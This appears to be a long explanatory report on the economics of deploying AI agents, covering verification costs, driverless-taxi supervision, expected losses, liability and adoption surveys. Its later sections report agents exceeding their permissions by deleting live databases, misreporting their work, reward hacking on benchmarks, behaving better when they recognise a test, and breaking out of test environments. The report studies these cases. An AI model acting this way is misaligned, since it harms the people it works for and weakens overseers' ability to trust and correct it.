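This method can't be used for most paid work. No program can confirm that a marketing plan will attract customers or that a contract covers the disputes that will arise. METR's test of evaluation designs and the Remote Labor Index both rely on human judges.

Some of this work is still cheap to check. A shop owner can tell within a minute whether a poster will do. But properly checking a translation into a language that nobody in the firm reads means hiring a translator, who may need almost as long to check it as to do the job. Once v exceeds w − a, AI isn't cheaper at any length unless the firm skips the check.

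The break-even formula relies on retrying failed attempts, which is a problem when results are delayed, because nobody can retry an attempt before learning that it failed. If an agent recommends a factory site and the choice turns out badly three years later, the firm has already built the factory. The firm could pay an expert to judge the recommendation before building, but the expert would also be predicting the outcome. Catalini and colleagues argue that such an expert's fee covers responsibility for the outcome as well as the hours spent reading. They also warn that an agent can do well on early signs of success, such as a good quarter, while the real problem stays hidden.

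When checks are expensive, firms often review only a sample of the work. If an agent is right 99 per cent of the time and a reviewer checks one task in ten and corrects any mistakes, 0.9 per cent of the finished work is still wrong. If the tasks are as long as the agent's half-life, the length at which it fails half the time, the same sampling leaves 45 per cent of the work wrong. Sampling therefore works for large numbers of short, routine tasks, but poorly for long tasks near the agent's time horizon.

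### How far AI reviewers can help

AI can also do the checking, which seems to remove the bottleneck. A firm could have one model review another's work and send a person only the cases it flags. Catalini and colleagues represent this by setting the cost of verification to the cost of a human check or an AI check, whichever is lower. The cost of an AI check falls as compute grows.

They object that the two systems may share blind spots. In an invented example, an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 80 right. A good AI reviewer and a poor one both approve 76 of the 80 correct results. The good reviewer also approves 2 of the 20 wrong ones, while the poor reviewer, which makes many of the same mistakes as the agent, approves 10.

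| | Good AI reviewer | Poor AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Results sent to a person | 22 | 14 |
| Results approved | 78 | 86 |
| Share of approved results that are wrong | 2.6% | 11.6% |

A poor AI reviewer appears to save more than a good one because it leaves the person less to do. Unless someone checks the results it approves, the firm sees only the savings. Catalini and colleagues describe the same problem across the economy, where the measured share of verified work can hold steady while its quality falls.

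They assume, without measuring them, that shared errors are common. Earlier tests suggest that the problem is real, at least when a model reviews its own work. Repeated runs of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in how well models identify their own wrong answers in web research. Neither result measures how well a different model would review the work, and a model might recognise a mistake that it would also have made.

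A reviewer is more useful if it has information that the agent didn't use. It might run the code, search for the original source of a claim, or work from the customer's instructions without seeing the agent's reasoning. A second reviewer of the same kind may add little. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same errors.

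A firm can find out fairly cheaply whether its reviewer is good or poor. It can plant known mistakes in the work and count how many the reviewer catches, or have a person check a random sample of the approved work. A sample of 100 would contain about 3 errors with the good reviewer in the example and about 12 with the poor one. When the outcomes of the work take years to appear, the sample check is only as accurate as the judgment of the person doing it.

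AI can also lower the cost of human checking by making the work easier to check. An agent that writes a research report can attach the exact passage behind each claim, and one that changes a program can supply a test that failed before the change and passes after it. The person checking still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim or the test covers the problem, but doesn't have to redo the research or trust a second model's opinion.

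## Driverless taxis and the cost of remote supervision

Human supervision is also a major cost for driverless taxis. But a taxi company can't check a ride afterwards and have the car try again, so someone has to be available while the car is moving. Whether removing the driver saves money therefore depends largely on how many cars one remote worker can support.

### Levels of automation and the driver's wage

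SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
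| 4 | Drives in set conditions and stops safely without help | Nothing within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) identifies Level 4 as the highest level in use today. Level 4 systems work only under set conditions, which might be one city, certain types of road or certain weather. A Level 2 system can work on more roads than a Level 4 taxi, provided the driver keeps watching.

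Private owners may pay for Level 2 because it makes a long drive less tiring, but a taxi company gains much less from it. Suppose a driver costs $30 an hour, and the extra sensors and computers cost $50,000 and last for 20,000 hours of driving, which adds $2.50 an hour. The company then pays $32.50 an hour instead of $30. Better software might prevent some crashes, but the company pays the same wage whether the driver steps in once an hour or once a month, and saves that wage only when the car no longer needs a driver.

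### What remote staff do

A car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can send a request for help to a remote worker when its software can't interpret a situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers answer specific requests rather than watch any car continuously. The car's software decides whether to follow their advice.

In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo lists tasks for its remote workers that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car resolves most of its requests for help before anyone answers. When a worker does answer, the exchange typically lasts seconds, and the worker then returns to a shared pool to help the next car. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a request,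 the truck is supposed to protect itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Remote driving differs from remote advice because a person steers one car over a video link and must see the road with almost no delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its remote workers are. Such delays matter less when workers only advise the car, because it stays in control while it waits. Tesla, by contrast, lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour.

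Remote advice can still cause mistakes. The Senate report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but in this case it didn't. Remote staff also can't prevent a mistake if the car never detects that it needs help.

### How many cars one person can support

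In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, although they have since loosened the rule. If a worker costs w an hour and supports n cars, then

labour cost per vehicle-hour = w / n

The table uses the same invented costs as before and assumes that remote workers cost as much as drivers.

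| Arrangement | Labour per vehicle-hour | Added hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi | $30.00 | none | $30.00 |
| Automated taxi with a watchful driver | $30.00 | $2.50 | $32.50 |
| Driverless, 3 cars per remote worker | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| Driverless, 43 cars per remote worker | $0.70 | $2.50 | $3.20 |

Going from 3 cars per worker to 43 saves $9.30 per car per hour, but doubling that to 86 would save only another 35 cents. At Waymo's staffing level, remote labour already costs so little that cheaper hardware or busier cars would matter more.

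The ratio of 43 cars per worker includes every car in the fleet, even those parked or charging. If two-thirds were on the road, each worker would support about 29, at a cost of just over $1 per vehicle-hour. Calculating the cost per ride avoids the need to estimate how many cars are on the road. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides at the time. At $30 an hour, that is about 88 cents a ride.

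Markey's office objects that none of the seven companies it asked would disclose how often remote staff step in. California's regulator has since published some of this data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote team helped a car. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles.

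These stops averaged 73 an hour across the state. If they arrived evenly and each took five minutes, about six people could handle them. Waymo needs more staff than that partly because requests don't arrive evenly and workers have other tasks. Average demand is a poor guide to safe staffing because a power cut that darkens every traffic light in a district could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once.

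### The costs that replace the driver

Besides driving, many taxi drivers clean the car, refuel it, notice when it makes a strange noise and park it at home. A driverless fleet needs separate workers and buildings for these jobs. Waymo's letter mentions mechanics, cleaners, security guards, electricians who maintain chargers, and builders of special depots. It describes remote workers as a relatively small part of the staff supporting the fleet, so the 88 cents is far below the full labour cost of a ride.

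Expanding a driverless taxi service into a new district costs money before it brings in any revenue. Waymo's cars travel only on roads mapped in advance, and the company employs professional drivers to test its software (Quartz, 2026).

Empty driving adds to the cost of each ride. In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a rider, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Its cars therefore drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 1.70 before. That would raise the cost per passenger mile by 13 per cent if the cost of each mile driven stayed the same. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for service in new areas. Remote help adds to this cost, because stops stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles while miles rose and rides fell, so there were more stops per ride.

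A larger fleet spreads the cost of software and research over more cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed. The plan lowers the cost of a ride only if enough passengers use the extra cars.

### Pony.ai and lower wages

The Chinese company Pony.ai is at an earlier commercial stage. Its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), list a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Robotaxi revenue was 165 per cent higher than a year earlier. The company as a whole, which also runs driverless trucks, still made an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million.

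*小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that individual cars now pay for themselves in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. That calculation leaves out central research and the costs of starting in new cities and expanding abroad. Operating expenses were $76.6 million in the quarter, or about $27,700 per robotaxi, though part of that went to the trucks.

Removing a driver saves less where wages are lower. If drivers and remote workers cost $6 an hour instead of $30, a driverless taxi with one remote worker for every three cars costs $4.50 an hour, including $2.50 for hardware, so the company saves only $1.50. Cutting the hardware cost by 70 per cent more than doubles the saving, to $3.25. Pony.ai has cut the parts cost of its latest driving kit by 70 per cent, and it is expanding in Europe, focusing on places with high fares. The company also says that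 insurance for its newest taxis costs about 40 per cent as much as for taxis with human drivers, down from about 50 per cent in 2025.

Among Pony.ai's competitors, Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October 2026, and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July. Huxiu considers a fall in the number of support staff one of the main tests of whether Pony.ai can keep its early lead.

### How safe the cars are

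If a driverless taxi crashed more often than a human driver, it would soon lose the money it saved on wages. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
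| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that companies must file with the federal government. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because a mile of driving is riskier in a dense city centre than in a quiet suburb.

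It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall to 74 per cent. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82 per cent difference, so the result doesn't depend on the estimate of unreported crashes.

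Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison using a different method. They read descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

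The IIHS study strongly supports Waymo's result, because it reached a similar figure without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. However, it relied on Waymo for mileage, since no other company published enough. Its judgments about which crashes to count were subjective, and some of its samples were very small. Waymo's rate in Austin, 3 per cent higher than the human rate, was based on only two crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowered the chance of an injury, a real benefit but not evidence of better driving.

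The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so neither comparison shows whether Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off. It's also too early to measure the effect on deaths precisely, because at the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes.

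IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to new places or other companies. The findings also don't cover freeways, which both studies excluded.

### Freeways and construction zones

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction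 zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

Construction closures are hard for an automated car because cones and workers can make even a day-old map wrong. Remote advice is also less useful at high speed, because a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in its lane to wait for an answer could cause a crash. On a city street, the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits.

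Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake, much as repeated runs of one AI model tend to fail on the same tasks. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the mistake involves one car, but a flaw in Waymo's software may affect the whole fleet. Once engineers have found a reliable fix, an update can also correct the flaw across the fleet.

Waymo responded to the ban by pausing freeway rides nationwide. The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

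Waymo began gradually restoring freeway service at the end of July, more than two months after the first halt began. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the freeway pause, but the data can't show how much of it the pause caused.

After the ban, Waymo's cars could still use surface streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). They still qualified as Level 4, which only requires a car to drive itself within set conditions, but the ban narrowed those conditions. A taxi with a human driver could again be much faster on a long trip across Los Angeles.

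## Losses from agents' errors and misconduct

Waymo's freeway pause showed that the loss from a mistake can be far larger than the immediate damage. Anyone who deploys an agent has to weigh the potential loss against what the agent saves.

Greater autonomy makes harmful mistakes more frequent and larger. Suppose an AI system misreads $1,000 as $10,000 on one invoice in a hundred. If a clerk checks each figure before payment and catches nine in ten of these errors, one payment in a thousand is wrong. If the system pays the invoices itself, without that check, it makes ten times as many wrong payments. If the cause is one supplier's unusual invoice format, the system may also pay 50 of that supplier's bills wrongly before anyone looks at the account.

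### When a saving justifies the risk

Let S be the saving from giving a task to an agent, q the chance of a harmful error and L the loss that error would cause. On average, the agent is worth using only if

S > q · L

In the earlier cost example, an agent saved $900 on a ten-hour task. At that saving, a 1 per cent chance of a harmful error is acceptable if the loss would be under $90,000, and a 10 per cent chance only if it would be under $9,000.

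The chance q is usually much smaller than the chance that the agent fails the task. The agent in that example failed half its attempts at ten-hour tasks, but a failed attempt that someone notices and discards costs little more than the computing. Only errors that take effect, such as a payment to the wrong account, count toward q. People make such errors too, so a fair comparison counts only the risk that the agent adds. If a clerk has a 0.5 per cent chance of making the same $90,000 mistake, using an agent with a 1 per cent chance raises the expected loss from $450 to $900, an increase of $450.

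Longer tasks often require access to more accounts, files and systems, which raises L and makes the rule harder to meet. The extra time alone doesn't necessarily have this effect. If each hour of a task adds $90 to the saving and 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the tolerable loss is $90,000 whether the task takes one hour or ten.

The rule is also based only on average losses, so it allows too much risk for a firm that couldn't survive a single large loss. Over 100 tasks with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one harmful error is 63 per cent. If each error costs $80,000, the agent still saves money on average, but one error could bankrupt a firm with $50,000 in reserve before it has saved enough to cover the loss.

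### Making the loss smaller

A deployer can often reduce L more easily than q. This invented example divides the 1 per cent risk among three kinds of error and adds a control for each.

| Possible error | Chance per task | Loss without control | Control | Loss with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes live data | 0.5% | $200,000 | A tested backup | $5,000 |
| Pays the wrong account | 0.4% | $100,000 | A $2,000 spending limit | $2,000 |
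| Sends out a confidential file | 0.1% | $500,000 | No access to the file | None |

Without controls, the expected loss is $1,900 per task, so a saving of $900 doesn't justify using the agent. With controls, the expected loss falls to $33, even though the agent tries to do the wrong thing just as often. If the controls also stop the agent from finishing one task in ten, the average saving falls to about $810, which is still far more than the expected loss.

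How well a control limits losses depends on its details. A $2,000 limit on each payment does little if the agent can make 50 payments, so the limit has to cover total spending. A backup is useless if the agent can delete it along with the original. Narrow permissions are the best protection against errors that no backup can undo, such as leaking a file.

Some losses also grow until someone notices them:

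L ≈ F + r · T

Here F is the immediate loss, r is the further loss per hour and T is the number of hours before someone steps in. An agent that sets a shop's prices too low and loses $50 an hour will lose $3,000 over a 60-hour weekend. A daily check would limit the loss to $1,200. Long unsupervised runs increase T, so an agent that works for days needs some monitoring even if nobody approves its individual steps.

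### Failures of deployed agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Despite instructions to change nothing, the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent wrongly reported that the deletion was permanent, but Lemkin managed to restore the data. His direct losses were therefore mostly time, on top of about $600 he had already paid in usage charges. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

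The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025, and that the agent deleted and rebuilt the system's environment. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that cloud customers in part of China use to examine their spending. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI, but narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption whoever was at fault. The company began requiring a second person to review such access.

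In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. The steepest drop came when the agent bought metal cubes and priced them below cost. This was an experiment with a small budget, so the agent could not lose much more than it was given.

These cases show what L can look like, but they provide little information about q because nobody has counted how many similar tasks went well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation, since it includes only cases in which something went wrong, though it is more useful for studying detection. In 25 of the cases, an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence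 from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also cause losses by cheating. It might pass the test for success without doing the work, or break a rule that would stop it from succeeding. Researchers call this reward hacking, because reinforcement learning can train a model to get a good score by any available means.

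In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in its tests. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

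The last column of the table applies the expected loss rule to a $900 saving, as if agents cheated equally often in ordinary work and every case caused a loss.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Largest loss that $900 would justify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $112,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | About $22,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | About $11,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | About $1,800 |
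| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | About $1,400 |

Neither assumption is realistic, since many shortcuts do no lasting harm and the scenarios may offer more temptation than a normal job. The larger differences between models still matter to a buyer, but smaller ones may not, because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

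Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers. A low cheating rate doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in a separate test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

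Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but it gives reason to suspect that tests understate cheating by the newest models.

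Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. A firm therefore can't assume that forbidding an action is as effective as withholding the permissions an agent would need to take it.

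AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as AI systems become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. In the rule, q would stay constant while L rose.

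### Agents that left test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for a way to pass a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later.

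Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents. The causes differed from those in OpenAI's case, although news reports often group them together as escapes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mistaking a real system for part of an exercise is less alarming than knowingly breaking out of one, but the affected organisations still suffered break-ins.

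Such an incident can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August while gathering records for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. If an agent had been causing damage every hour, the losses would have accumulated for seven months before anyone noticed.

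Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that agents AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities. All but two involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

None of these disclosures includes an estimate of the financial damage. They are also weak evidence of how an office agent will behave, because these agents had been told to attack computer systems, and Anthropic's ran without the safeguards built into its released models. But an office agent's boundaries may also fail through a hidden flaw or a simple setup error. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other protections, according to Fortune (2026).

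### Who pays

The firm that deploys an agent usually bears the loss first. Contracts for AI services typically cap the vendor's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $2,000 a year and loses $90,000 could recover at most $2,000 from the vendor, unless it has negotiated better terms or the law overrides the cap.

The firm may also have to honour what its system tells outsiders. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because a chatbot on the airline's website had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A firm would probably find it even harder to disown a transaction its agent had completed than advice like this. In most US states, an automated system can already form a binding contract without human review.

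Product liability lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without a contract with it, and often without proving carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data. The directive doesn't cover ordinary business losses, so a company whose agent wipes its sales records still has to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier.

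Insurance could cover some of the gap, but some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought US regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude claims related to AI. Specialists such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that year, do offer cover for agents.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $90,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $9 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If all the firms use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $900 million in one year out of a hundred. Few insurers could cover the second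 case at the same price as the first.

Regulators can shift some of the cost back to developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, but it doesn't compensate the organisations that their agents broke into, which would have to seek damages separately.

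The summer's incidents may be the first test of these powers. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

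The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this. If it doesn't, the Commission will have much less power over models during testing, when the most serious known incidents happened, than after release.

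### Whether the strongest models are safe to release

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's models with reasoning much like the deployer's rule. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) is low, and treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For catastrophic harm, though, L is enormous and nobody can estimate q from past losses, so the conclusion depends on indirect evidence about what the models can do and how they tend to behave.

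METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

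This is limited reassurance, because the conclusion depends on what models can't do and needs frequent updating as their capabilities change, which they do faster than any other part of the argument. A second assessment, made with much more access, found signs of such change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

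Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. One researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said developers have no reliable way to align models, only methods that "nudge" them toward better behaviour. On that view, more testing and patching won't make the strongest models trustworthy. Those who think the problem is fixable can point to the tracker, where the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than most. But cheating on office tasks may be a poor guide to how models behave when the stakes are high.

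In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, by contrast, said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then decided to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, which restricts customers rather than agents.

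Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse by customers, but not the risk from the model's own actions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. In its report, Anthropic considers misaligned models more likely to cause catastrophic harm when used inside the company, where agents work on the systems that build and monitor later models, than when used outside it.

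## How far firms and users have adopted autonomous AI

Few organisations use AI agents as heavily as the companies that develop them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In early October, only about a quarter of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI for anything in the previous two weeks.

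These two figures measure different things. The Census Bureau counts how many firms use AI, but not how much autonomy they give it or whether they produce more as a result. Everyone in an office could use a chatbot to polish emails while giving it almost no autonomy. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more output either, since a programmer might let an agent run all night and then throw the code away.

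### How many firms and workers use AI

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share using AI rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The figure then jumped, mainly because the Bureau changed its question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" but since November 2025 has asked about AI in any business function.

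On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent. About 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50.

The series may soon have another break. Because of an executive order, the survey has asked since October 19 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Nobody yet knows whether the new name will change people's answers.

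Other surveys give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census with a McKinsey survey and payment records from Ramp, which handles business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Gallup surveys employees instead of firms.

| Source | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
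| Census Bureau | A US business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp | A US business in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Gallup | A US employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
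| Gallup | A US employee uses AI at work every day | 16% |

The figures differ largely because the surveys sample different organisations. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most US businesses are small. The Census figure is the best guide to the typical business, but it understates the share of workers whose employers use AI, because large firms employ more people each.

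How often people use AI may matter more than any of these totals. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, fewer than a third of the employees who used AI at work used it daily.

### Other countries, and where the chips are

International comparisons are harder still, and the figures for other countries are about a year older. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to about 5 per cent in Romania. The EU average is close to the US figure for November 2025, but unlike the US survey, Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and doesn't limit its question to the past two weeks.

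The Bank of Korea reported in August 2025 that about 52 per cent of workers in South Korea used generative AI for their jobs. Gallup's figure for the United States a year later was similar, at 53 per cent, but it includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

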